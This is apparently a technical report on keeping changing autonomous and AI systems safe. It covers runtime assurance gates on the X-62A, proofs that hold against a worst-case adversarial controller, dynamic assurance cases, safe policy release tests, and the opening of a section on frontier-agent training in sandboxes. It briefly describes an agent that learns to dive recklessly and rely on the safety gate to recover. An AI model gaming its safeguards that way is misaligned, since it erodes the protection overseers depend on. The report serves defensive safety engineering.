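In 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed the lack of real-world sensors among the X-62A's limitations. The Test Pilot School began to address this in April 2026 with the HAVE HEAT project, in which an agent used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests. This is the manufacturer's own count, and it omits the number of attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated from it.

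A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed an outside developer's agent and tested enhanced safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. The safeguards were therefore changing as well as the agents, and a new safety rule needs its own evidence.

Lockheed Martin has also tested SAFE, a controller that adapts in flight, on the X-62A. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* reports that SAFE corrected the baseline system during flight, without engineers having to adjust it on the ground. The Air Force is extending its work with AI agents to other aircraft. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported in July that tests had begun on more F-16s under a programme called VENOM.

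### Keeping the fallback possible

The trips resemble a design called Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of its co-authors. In a Simplex system, a runtime gate checks each action the main controller proposes. If the gate rejects an action, a simpler, separately verified fallback controller takes over, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. On the X-62A, the fallback is the automatic stabilisation followed by the safety pilot.

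The gate has to do more than reject actions that would immediately break a limit. Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum height, and its fallback is a pull-up that takes one second to start and then reduces the rate of descent by 20 m/s every second. From a descent rate of r metres per second, the pull-up uses this much height:

r + r²/40

At 100 m/s that is 350 m. Suppose the gate makes one decision every second and checks only that the aircraft will still be above the minimum a second later. It would allow a 100 m/s dive to continue at 400 m above the minimum. A second later, the aircraft would be 300 m above the minimum, too low for the pull-up to keep it from going below, although it would not yet have broken any limit.

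A correct gate checks whether the pull-up would still work after the proposed action. It allows another second of diving only from 450 m or higher. At 400 m it rejects the action, and the aircraft levels out with 50 m to spare.

In general, let F be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, and let f(x, a) be the state that follows if the system takes action a in state x. The gate admits a only if

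f(x, a) is in F.

If the system starts in F, every admitted action leaves it in F, so the fallback always works when needed. This argument does not depend on the controller's parameters, θ, so engineers could in principle change them freely.

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of gate. A switching gate hands control to a planned manoeuvre and then returns it. A latched gate keeps the fallback in control until the system meets specified conditions. A filtering gate makes small changes to the proposed action, for example by choosing the closest action that satisfies every safety constraint.

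### Testing a gate in the air

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gate called Guardrails on the X-62A in September 2024. It continually predicts what would happen if the fallback started now. If x(τ) is the predicted state τ seconds into the fallback, the safety margin is the smaller of two numbers:

the lowest value of h(x(τ)) for τ between 0 and T

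h_b(x(T))

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from breaking a limit, and h_b is at least zero only if the fallback has reached a condition it can maintain safely. As the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region, Guardrails blends more of the fallback's command into the pilot's. A weight λ sets the blend, from 0 (only the pilot's command) to 1 (only the fallback's).

The fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. At speed V and bank angle φ, its radius is V²/(g·tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. An aircraft at 200 m/s needs about 2.4 km to turn away from a boundary straight ahead if it banks at 60 degrees, but 1.1 km at 75 degrees. A more capable fallback therefore lets the main controller fly closer to the boundary, but the steeper turn raises the load on the aircraft and pilot from 2 g to about 3.9 g.

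Over five flights and 14 test points, pilots tried to break limits on height, position and load. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. In another, the pilot rolled aggressively towards a boundary for about 25 seconds, and Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. In their simplified model, the load could not exceed its limits as long as the gate restricted the commanded load. On the real aircraft, delays between command and response that the model left out caused the excess.

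All these tests used human pilots, so they did not show how Guardrails would work with a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related gate supervising a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### Why checking one action at a time fails

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives general conditions for replacing the controller without repeating the safety argument. The "generator" is whatever proposes the actions, such as a neural network or a planner that uses a language model. The September preprint is labelled "Draft v0.5", so its theorems are best treated as provisional, though the main proofs are short enough to follow.

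They begin with a common kind of gate that tests each proposed action separately. Suppose every action the controller might propose is unsafe, and the gate wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time. Many planners generate several candidates or try again after a rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe actions gets through is about 40%, as it was for ten bad medical updates. With 50 candidates it is

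1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The controller does not need to be hostile for this to happen. It only needs to keep trying.

These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. If one measurement error affected every test in the same way, the risk would remain 5% however many attempts were made. In the worst case the errors never coincide, and ten attempts carry a 50% risk. The designer could divide an error budget among the attempts, as Feng and colleagues do for tests of medical updates, but would have to limit their number, because a budget for ten attempts gives no guarantee for an eleventh.

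Wan and colleagues' solution is to certify a whole set of actions before the gate considers any proposal. In the diving example, suppose the altimeter reads 500 m above the minimum and is accurate to within 50 m. The aircraft could then be as low as 450 m above the minimum. If it can adjust its descent rate immediately, every rate up to 100 m/s is safe for the next second, so the gate certifies that whole range. The controller can then propose a thousand different rates, and any that the gate admits will be safe as long as the altimeter's error is within 50 m. If the error exceeds 50 m 1% of the time, the risk of admitting an unsafe rate in that decision is at most 1%, however many rates the controller proposes.

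Better sensors also make the gate less restrictive. With an altimeter accurate to 10 m, the gate could certify descent rates up to about 105 m/s.

### A bound that does not mention the controller

Let A(x) be the set of actions that are safe in state x and keep the fallback possible, and let Â be the set that the gate certifies. The gate fails if Â contains any action outside A(x). Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of this failure equals the probability that the worst possible controller gets such an action past the gate. No controller can exceed the gate's failure probability, because it can only execute proposals from Â. If Â contains an action outside A(x), a sufficiently adversarial and well-informed controller will propose it.

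Over T decisions, the probability that the system ever breaks its safety requirement satisfies

P(violation) ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

Each ᾱ is an upper limit on the chance that the gate fails at that decision, and η is an upper limit on the chance that the design-time certificate does not hold. The certificate is the evidence engineers prepared before operation that the system stays safe if it takes only actions from A(x) or uses the fallback. The bound still holds whatever controller is swapped in, even a hostile one mid-flight.

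This result addresses the problem with the driverless-car gate that handled an old model's errors well but a new model's badly. A certified set has to be safe whichever model chooses from it, even one that always picks the most dangerous action.

The sum can still become large. A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so even a one-in-a-million risk per decision adds up to 3.6%. Wan and colleagues recommend instead that engineers bound the chance, Γ, that the true state ever leaves the estimated range during the operation. If the gate calculates the safe set without random tests or sampling, the total risk is at most Γ + η.

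The controller must also have no way to bypass the gate. A direct connection to the control surfaces would break this rule, and so would a shortcut that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence, because a bad update could make it report high confidence in a wrong command.

Most of the difficulty is in η, which has to cover errors in the aircraft model, such as the missing delay behind the Guardrails overshoot, for every controller that might fly. If engineers fitted the model to data from gentle flying, a new agent that flies mostly at the edge of the flight envelope could expose errors that the old one never encountered, so η would have to include them from the start. The X-62A's fallback also relies partly on a human, so a certificate would need some limit on how often that person fails to recover the aircraft.

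### When two situations look alike

Even an ideal calculation cannot recover information that the gate's sensors do not measure. Suppose flying straight ahead is safe when another aircraft is 10 km away (situation x) but unsafe when it is 1 km away (situation x′). An infrared sensor that measures direction much better than distance might return similar readings in both situations.

Wan and colleagues express the limit with three quantities. The first, ᾱ, is the highest permitted chance that the gate certifies an unsafe action in x′. The second, β, is the highest permitted chance that it refuses the useful action in x. The third, δ, measures how different the observations are. It is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any observable event, so it is 0 if they look identical and 1 if the sensors can always distinguish them. Then

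ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts from x′, where the gate certifies flying straight ahead with probability at most ᾱ. This probability differs by at most δ between x′ and x, so in x the gate certifies the same action with probability at most ᾱ + δ. But the gate is supposed to certify that action in x with probability at least 1 − β, so 1 − β is at most ᾱ + δ.

If δ is 0.1 and the gate may certify an unsafe action at most 1% of the time, β must be at least 0.89. This means the gate would block the aircraft from flying straight ahead in at least 89% of the cases where doing so was safe. A better controller cannot lower this minimum, because the limit applies to the gate.

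More measurements may help, but slowly. For a standard model with random sensor noise, taking four times as many measurements at most doubles the upper bound on δ. If the sensor's expected readings are the same in both situations, no number of measurements will distinguish the two situations.

Safe operation may still be possible. Engineers could show in advance that no other aircraft can get within 1 km, perhaps because the test range is closed. The gate could also certify a gentle turn that is safe at either distance, or hand over to the fallback if no action is safe in both situations.

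### A monitor that uses learned outputs

A gate can also be too cautious because its own sensing is simple. Perception Simplex, an earlier system for driverless cars, uses a lidar method that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance d whose height is at least k·d + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the car's neural network misses such an obstacle, the monitor brakes the car to a full stop. But the monitor has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

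Synergistic Simplex gives the monitor the neural network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if the lane detector and the network's obstacle detector do not depend on each other's output. An error in obstacle detection then cannot corrupt the lane information the monitor uses to correct that error.

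The monitor is not allowed to use anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then hide an obstacle from both the network and the monitor. It is also not allowed to use outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, because that would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the driving network miss a stationary obstacle and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the network alone crashed every time and both Simplex designs always stopped safely. With the obstacle near the lane but outside it, nothing crashed, and these were the completion rates:

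| Design | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

If the two Simplex designs were equally likely to finish, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time. Synergistic Simplex can also send information in the other direction, so the driving software can plan a new route around an obstacle before the monitor has to brake. In a separate simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. The researchers have not tested both links together, and they assumed stationary obstacles and working sensors.

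The formal guarantee still covers only cases in which obstacle detection alone fails. In other cases, Synergistic Simplex can be more dangerous than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.5 if no monitor corrects it, and a lane error misleads the monitor with probability 0.4. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, Bansal and colleagues' model gives a 60% chance of an unsafe action with no monitor, 20% with Perception Simplex and 36% with Synergistic Simplex.

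How often both fail together therefore matters, and their definition of independence does not determine it. Two detectors can meet that definition and still share a camera or an early processing stage. In the tests, both outputs came from a single end-to-end driving model. Retraining such a model could make both worse at once, for instance on wet roads at night.

### Gates that change

Using learned outputs also brings part of the learning loop back into the safety case. Wan and colleagues consider it harmless for the gate to remove actions from the certified set based on unverified suggestions. The lane estimates in Synergistic Simplex add actions instead, since they let the car keep moving where it would otherwise have stopped. If engineers retrain the lane detector, they change the gate and need new evidence that the lane estimates are good enough.

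A gate can become outdated even if nobody changes it. Suppose engineers set its error margins using one agent's flights, and the height estimate was within 50 m on 99% of them. A new agent might fly more inverted manoeuvres, during which the altimeter is less accurate. The 99% figure came from the old agent's flights, so it no longer applies. Wan and colleagues make the same objection to statistical methods that calibrate a gate on one controller's normal behaviour. The guarantee survives a change of agent only if the margins hold for any way of flying that the gate permits.

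If the gate itself learned in flight, it would need the kind of assurance it was supposed to make unnecessary for the controller. One option is to let the gate learn only to become stricter. An aircraft could learn that its brakes or engines had become weaker and certify fewer actions, but it would need approval before certifying more. This would be safe as long as the fallback still worked with the weaker equipment, though a series of false alarms could leave the aircraft unable to do anything useful.

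### Hazards nobody specified

A gate enforces only the requirements that somebody has written down. Height is easy to specify, but a sensible response to a confused pilot in another aircraft is much harder. A gate that checked only for collisions would not have blocked the school-bus violations that Waymo linked to its August 2025 release.

Hobbs and colleagues looked for missing requirements before designing a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. For each command in the system, they considered what would happen if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or too short, or did not come at all. They treated the safety trips as a second gate behind one for collisions and airspace boundaries. This kind of search is useful because it covers people as well as interactions between components that work as designed.

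The proposed test also avoided many hazards by restricting the conditions. Flights would take place in daylight and good visibility, with the leader flying a planned manoeuvre. If an unexpected aircraft came close, the safety pilot would take over. An aircraft without a pilot would instead need either a much smaller operational design domain or a gate that handles other traffic.

### Frequent fallback and useless safety

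A new controller can also change how often the fallback operates. Suppose each use of the fallback has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident. An agent that triggers it once every 100 flights adds a risk of one in a million per flight. An update that triggers it five times per flight raises this to one in 2,000, even if the gate makes no mistakes. The bound from Wan and colleagues still holds only if η already allowed for that many uses. Engineers who estimated η from the old agent's record would not have a valid certificate for the new one.

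Frequent switching between two stable controllers can also cause instability, as in the toy example from the X-15 case. A latched gate reduces this risk by keeping the fallback in control for longer, but this prolongs the interruption to the mission.

If the fallback is safe, a gate could meet any safety target by certifying no actions, but the aircraft would then spend every flight in its fallback manoeuvre. Updates therefore still need a release test for usefulness, even when the safety argument does not depend on the controller. This test can be much smaller than one for rare accidents. About 200 simulated missions with each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in the completion rate from 90% to 80%.

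The gate can also affect what the controller learns. Hobbs and colleagues note that a gate can protect a system while it explores during training. But if an agent receives a reward for descending quickly and the gate always pulls it up in time, the agent may learn to dive at full speed and rely on the gate to recover. Its training data would contain no crashes, so nothing would discourage this behaviour. Engineers could record what the agent proposed as well as what the aircraft did, and penalise the agent whenever the gate intervened.

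## Underwater and taxiing vehicles: renewing the safety case in operation

On the X-62A, the safety argument is supposed to stay the same when the controller changes. Another approach is to update the argument as the vehicle or its surroundings change, using evidence gathered during operation. Researchers have tried this, mostly in simulation, with an underwater survey vehicle that reconfigures itself and an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway.

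### An underwater vehicle that checks its options

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called ENTRUST. Its main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that all measure the same property of the water, such as salinity. Operators cannot communicate with the vehicle during a mission, so its software has to decide which sensors to run and how fast to travel if a sensor slows down or fails.

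It works to four requirements:

- The vehicle must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements in every 10 m.
- The sensors must use no more than 120 joules in every 10 m.
- If several configurations meet both limits, the software must choose the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and travel time.
- If the software finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, the vehicle must stop.

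Here θ consists of the speed and the on/off setting of each sensor. With 21 speeds between 1 and 5 m/s and seven combinations of sensors, there are 147 configurations.

The software predicts the effect of each one from a probabilistic model. Engineers fix the structure of the model before the mission but leave the measurement rates blank, and the software fills in the rates it observes. If we ignore the energy for switching sensors on and off, the predictions for a speed v are simple:

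accurate measurements per 10 m = (10/v) × (sum of r × p over the active sensors)

energy per 10 m = (10/v) × (sum of r × e over the active sensors)

Here r is a sensor's measurement rate, p is the probability that a measurement is accurate enough at that speed, and e is the energy per measurement. Whenever a rate changes significantly, a program called PRISM recalculates the results for every configuration. The software discards configurations that break a limit and selects the most economical of the rest.

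In one simulated mission, the vehicle starts at 2.8 m/s with sensors 2 and 3 each taking four measurements a second, which gives about 29 measurements every 10 m. Sensor 3 then slows to one per second, and the total falls to about 18, which is too few even if every measurement is accurate. The software switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off and raises the speed to 3.2 m/s, which brings the total back to about 28. Calinescu and colleagues tested other faults in the same mission and calculated what would have happened if the vehicle had kept its original configuration.

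| Fault | Accurate measurements per 10 m without adaptation | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows | 13 | Sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m/s |
| Sensor 2 slows | 15 | Sensors 1 and 3 at 3.1 m/s |
| Sensors 2 and 3 slow | 7 | Sensor 1 at 2.1 m/s |

The software also briefly switched the faulty sensors on from time to time and returned to the original configuration when they recovered. In further simulations with three to six sensors and randomly chosen energy costs, it found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and stopped the vehicle when none did.

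### Completing an assurance case at sea

Engineers write most of the vehicle's assurance case before launch. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by a piece of evidence. Some of this evidence is available in advance. The program UPPAAL checked every possible sequence of events in a model of the controller. It confirmed nine general properties, including that the controller never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes. It also confirmed that the vehicle stops if the analysis takes longer than two seconds. The slowest check of a general property took less than 12 minutes.

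The claims about measurements, energy and cost depend on conditions during the mission, so engineers leave placeholders for them. After each reconfiguration, the software fills them in with the new calculations and stores that version of the case, so auditors can later see why the vehicle changed its configuration. Where people supervise the system, they can also use the completed case to decide whether to approve a major change.

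Checking all 147 configurations took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop, within the two-second limit, but the time grows exponentially with the size of the system. Six sensors with the same 21 speeds would give 1,323 configurations, and each would take longer to check because the model would be larger. Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They report that storing recent results and checking likely future configurations in advance made a related version more than ten times faster in many scenarios.

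This is much easier than verifying a retrained neural network. Even a toy network with ten weights, each limited to ten values, would have ten billion settings. At 10 milliseconds each, checking them all would take more than three years. The larger obstacle is that engineers have no formula for how changing a million weights affects a network's ability to find a runway in fog, as they do for how many measurements a sensor will take at 3.2 m/s.

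### When the model misses a fault

The new evidence is reliable only if the model behind it is accurate. In this example, the software starts a new analysis only when a sensor's measurement rate changes. Suppose both active sensors normally give accurate readings 75% of the time, producing about 21 accurate measurements in 10 m. If sensor 3's accuracy halves but its rate stays the same, the true figure falls to about 16. The software does not recalculate, so the assurance case still contains the claim that the vehicle meets the requirement of 20.

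*ACCESS* (2024) describes one way to look for such faults. In its assurance case for an underwater vehicle, software re-evaluates an item of evidence during the mission by feeding the sensor readings into a model of the sensors' reliability. An engineer still has to anticipate which faults the readings could reveal. If all the sensors drifted in the same direction, comparing their readings would show nothing unusual.

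ENTRUST also leaves much of the safety argument to other methods. Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct and that the vehicle obeys the commands to reconfigure. They ran their tests in a simulator. The fallback is to stop the vehicle, which is safe only if nothing is likely to hit it or carry it away.

### Confidence on the runway

Asaadi and colleagues studied an unmanned aircraft that follows a runway's centreline. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the nose wheel's distance from the line and the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft should stay within 2 m of the centreline.

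The network was a frozen model, so the case is about changing evidence, not about learning in service. What changed from moment to moment was the estimated probability that the aircraft was where it should be:

Pr(|y| < 2 m)

Here y is the aircraft's true distance from the centreline. Asaadi and colleagues call such a probability an assurance measure. The aircraft cannot observe y directly, so a statistical model estimates it by combining the previous position, the network's last estimates, a detector for unusual images, and a separate classifier that estimates the position from the current image. The model also predicts the next two seconds, roughly how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit.

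Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 90% probability that the aircraft is within the limit, or odds of 9 to 1. The next image is four times as likely to come from an aircraft outside the limit as from one inside it, so the odds fall to 9 to 4. The probability that the aircraft is outside the limit is now 4/13, or about 31%.

That would be enough to raise the alarm, because the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds once this probability reaches 30%. The software turns the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop, taking into account how likely the aircraft is to run off the side. The engineers chose 30% by judgement, to prevent excursions without stopping the aircraft too often. In a one-off decision, the threshold would make sense if missing a violation were about 2.3 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily (0.7/0.3). That ratio seems low for leaving the runway,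 but an aircraft that has just crossed the 2 m limit still has some time to correct its course.

The tests used a flight simulator to compare the assurance measure with the network's own estimate of the distance, under conditions not used in developing either one. One version of the network was trained on clear and overcast afternoons, and the other on clear mornings and afternoons.

| Training conditions | Test conditions | Violations recognised by network / measure | False alarms from network / measure |
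|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 15% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 17% / 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 13% / 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 0% / 2% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 0% / 20% |

The last row gives the best reason to use a separate measure. Under an overcast sky, the network detected almost none of the violations, and nothing in its output would have warned the controller. The assurance measure detected 99% of the violations, but it also raised an alarm in a fifth of the situations where the aircraft was within the limit, so an aircraft that responded to every alarm might make little progress.

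Asaadi and colleagues are only "cautiously optimistic" about these results. Part of the measure is learned from about 37,000 simulated images, so the measure needs its own assurance. It also uses the same camera as the network, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. Like the driverless-car gate, it would need new tests whenever engineers retrained the network.

### From a drop in confidence to a new argument

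A drop in confidence that lasts a few seconds may be a reason to slow down, but it is rarely a reason to write a new safety argument. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, summarise the traditional view that people should not update arguments often, because an argument that needs changing after operation was invalid from the start. That is a useful warning against rewriting the argument to fit whatever happened, but an argument may also need changing because later data prove a reasonable estimate wrong.

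*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) deals with such estimates for autonomous taxiing by connecting safety indicators, which engineers measure in operation, to the risk assessment in the safety case. Suppose engineers assumed in the assessment that an aircraft crosses the 2 m limit once in 1,000 taxi runs. They would expect about five crossings in 5,000 runs. A count of 12 or more would occur less than 1% of the time at that rate, so if they recorded 12, they would raise the estimate and then check whether the remaining safeguards still kept the overall risk acceptable.

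This work needs data from many missions and people who can act on that data, so it should be done on the ground. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the assurance case to the software that operators already use to monitor a remote vehicle. Operators could then see both a new fault and the claims it affects.

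### A release test for a learned policy

None of these methods establishes whether a newly learned decision rule is better than the old one. For that, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, offer a release test based on recorded experience. They published it in 2015 for reinforcement learning, where a decision rule is called a policy. The user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable error probability δ. The chance that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum is then at most δ. If the minimum is the performance of the current policy π, the test for a candidate π′ is:

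deploy π′ only if L(π′, D, δ) > ρ(π)

Here ρ is a policy's average score, D is the recorded data, and L is a lower confidence bound on the candidate's average score.

The difficulty is that π produced the data, while the test is about π′. A technique called importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to recorded missions that π′ would have been more likely to produce. For mission i with score R(i), the weight is a product over all the decisions in the mission:

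w(i) = product of π′(a | x) / π(a | x)

The expression π(a | x) is the probability that π takes action a in situation x. The estimated score of π′ is the average of w(i) × R(i) over n missions. One version of the lower bound is

L = average − t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted scores and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence.

Suppose an underwater vehicle surveys each site with either a wide or a narrow search pattern. The current policy chooses the wide pattern 80% of the time. Over 1,000 missions, 560 of 800 wide searches succeed and 180 of 200 narrow ones do, so its success rate is 74%. A candidate policy would use each pattern half the time. Each wide search gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each narrow one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the candidate's estimated success rate is

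(560 × 0.625 + 180 × 2.5)/1,000 = 80%.

The lower bound is about 75.6%, so the candidate passes. With the same success rates but only 200 missions, the lower bound would be about 70%, and the candidate would fail.

Better candidates can fail for lack of data, especially if each mission involves many decisions. If a record contains 20 decisions that each have a weight of 2.5, the weights multiply to about 90 million, and a few such records can dominate the average. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes keeping the weights smaller by mixing the new policy with the old one in various proportions and selecting the mixture with the highest lower bound. However, its comparison of methods includes settings of δ as high as 0.9 and even 1, which leave 10% confidence or none. A test with such settings might approve more updates, but it would offer little protection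 against harmful ones.

### What the recorded data must contain

The guarantee depends on the old policy having sometimes taken the actions that the new one would take. If the vehicle had always used the wide pattern, the data would contain no evidence about the narrow one, and the weight formula would divide by zero. This condition is hard to meet for safety-critical vehicles because their controllers usually make no random choices. Making a vehicle experiment also has drawbacks, and some actions are too dangerous to try.

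Distribution shift can also undermine the result. If every narrow search took place in calm water, the 90% success rate may not hold in a strong current. The missions used to test the candidate must not be used to train it.

The formula for L above adds another risk because it assumes that the average is normally distributed. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee relies on a false but reasonable assumption, as the guarantee here does. A stricter formula avoids the assumption but needs more data.

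Testing many updates also weakens the guarantee, as it does for medical devices. The 2015 paper stated that the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ, which rises with every round.

The test also covers only the chosen score. If that score counts only completed surveys, a policy that completes more of them but loses an extra vehicle every 10,000 missions would pass easily.

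### Approving uses one at a time

The authority could also change what it permits as evidence accumulates. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* proposes approving pairs of uses and contexts, such as parcel delivery in a suburb, and revising the list over time. In this report's notation, revising the list changes the certificate's set of conditions E instead of θ. The idea comes partly from drug regulation, where regulators may first approve a medicine for a limited use and then for wider ones.

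Testing has three stages. Developers first test models and software in the laboratory, then put the real system into difficult but controlled conditions to find out where it fails. Finally, they deploy it within its approved uses and monitor it closely, partly to find cases where it does what its designers specified but not what its users want. They can return to an earlier stage whenever the evidence shows they need to.

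The paper's example is a delivery drone that has to land wherever it is when it loses its wireless connection, possibly on a delivery robot. In each step of the model, p₁ is the probability of losing the connection and p₂ the probability of regaining it. If the two are equal, the drone completes at least about 93% of its deliveries without an incident. If later testing shows that they differ, engineers have to recalculate. The authority might allow flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15, a limit that could allow flights in the suburbs but not in a city with many concrete buildings.

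Suppose a drone loses its connection in 4 of 40 steps in a suburb. The estimate of p₁ is 10%, but its 95% upper bound is about 21%, so the drone cannot yet fly there without extra supervision. If it loses the connection in 40 of 400 steps, the upper bound falls to about 13%, and the authority could approve flights in the suburb. For the city, the developer could install a better radio or land the drone only on rooftops, where it would not meet the robot. In the model, rooftop landings remove the risk whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, though the drone may have to wait a long time for the robot to move.

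This approach handles uncertainty about the environment well. It is less helpful if the drone's software keeps changing, because an update to its route planning could make the old test results irrelevant even if the radio signal stayed the same. *Dynamic certification* would then have to go back to an earlier stage. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the process as one that "terminates yet starts again". *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) extends the proposal to robots and other AI systems with bodies, and counts the record of decisions among its benefits. However, regulators would need legal powers to approve systems in stages and enough staff to keep reconsidering them.

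### Finding the claims that need new evidence

Recent work on continuous assurance tries to reduce the work involved in that repetition. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops for retrieval at a higher one. The paper proposes linking each claim in the robot's assurance case to its evidence and, where useful, to a monitor. If confidence in a claim fell below a set value, such as 0.95, the software would reopen it.

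After an update, engineers would classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They would then estimate how much work each new piece of evidence requires. Software could repeat simple calculations, while people would review complex or high-stakes claims. If the robot received a new battery, for example, engineers might recalculate its range and keep the evidence for its radiation thresholds.

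So far, the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment. A software tool rewrites the affected part of the argument when the results of one verification program change, but engineers still have to link results from the other program by hand. Automatic rewriting keeps the argument consistent with its evidence, but it does not show that the argument is sound or that engineers identified every claim an update affects. Identifying those claims is the harder problem for a retrained network.

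In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine why assurance for AI-based systems falls short of the standard for conventional ones. They make a similarly modest claim, suggesting that a combination of extensions to existing methods may narrow the gap.

### Should a system certify itself?

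One objection to ENTRUST is that a vehicle should not certify itself. ENTRUST uses the same model to select a configuration and to produce the evidence that it is acceptable, so one mistake in the model can lead to both a bad choice and a convincing argument for it. This can happen with the sensor that loses accuracy without slowing down.

The objection is right about authority, but it does not rule out automated evidence. Software can calculate that a configuration should give 28 measurements in 10 m, but people must decide whether 20 are enough, whether the model is good enough to rely on, and who bears the risk if it is wrong. An authority could make these decisions for the underwater vehicle before launch by approving the requirements, the model, the 147 configurations and the stopping rule. The software would then apply those decisions during the mission. It could raise the speed from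 2.8 to 3.2 m/s because the approval already covered both speeds, but it could not add a new speed or lower the requirement to 15 measurements.

The same division works for a learned policy. The developer's software can calculate the lower confidence bound, but the developer should not be free to change δ, the score or the test data after seeing the result. An independent assessor could hold back some of the data and repeat the calculation. It is reasonable to let software stop the taxiing aircraft at once, since waiting for a person would be more dangerous. Permission to taxi in weather that the original approval excluded can wait until the aircraft is parked.

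Human approval is a weak safeguard if it becomes a formality. An operator who receives 50 assurance cases a day will probably not read them closely, and a case that software generated from a faulty model may look as thorough as a correct one. It would be better to review fewer changes and check some predictions against independent measurements. After a survey, for instance, engineers could compare some of the vehicle's readings with water samples from the same places, which could reveal a loss of accuracy that the vehicle's own model missed.

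## Frontier AI: training runs and agents that keep memories

Engineers could list all 147 of the underwater vehicle's configurations before launch, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose AI model. Testing one fixed version of such a model can also miss two problems. A training run can cause harm before there is a finished model to test, and an agent can start to behave differently after release even though its weights have not changed.

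OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the companies with the most capable models, often called frontier models. Both turn language models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so the models can act on a computer as well as write text.

### Learning by acting on real computers

In most of the earlier cases, the learning loop could do no harm until its output went into service. A driving model that crashes in a simulator hurts nobody. Reinforcement learning (RL) for agents is riskier because the practice takes place on real computers. A round of training goes roughly like this:

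1. The model receives a task, such as repairing a faulty program.
2. It runs commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the commands can reach.
3. A grader, which may be another model, scores the result.
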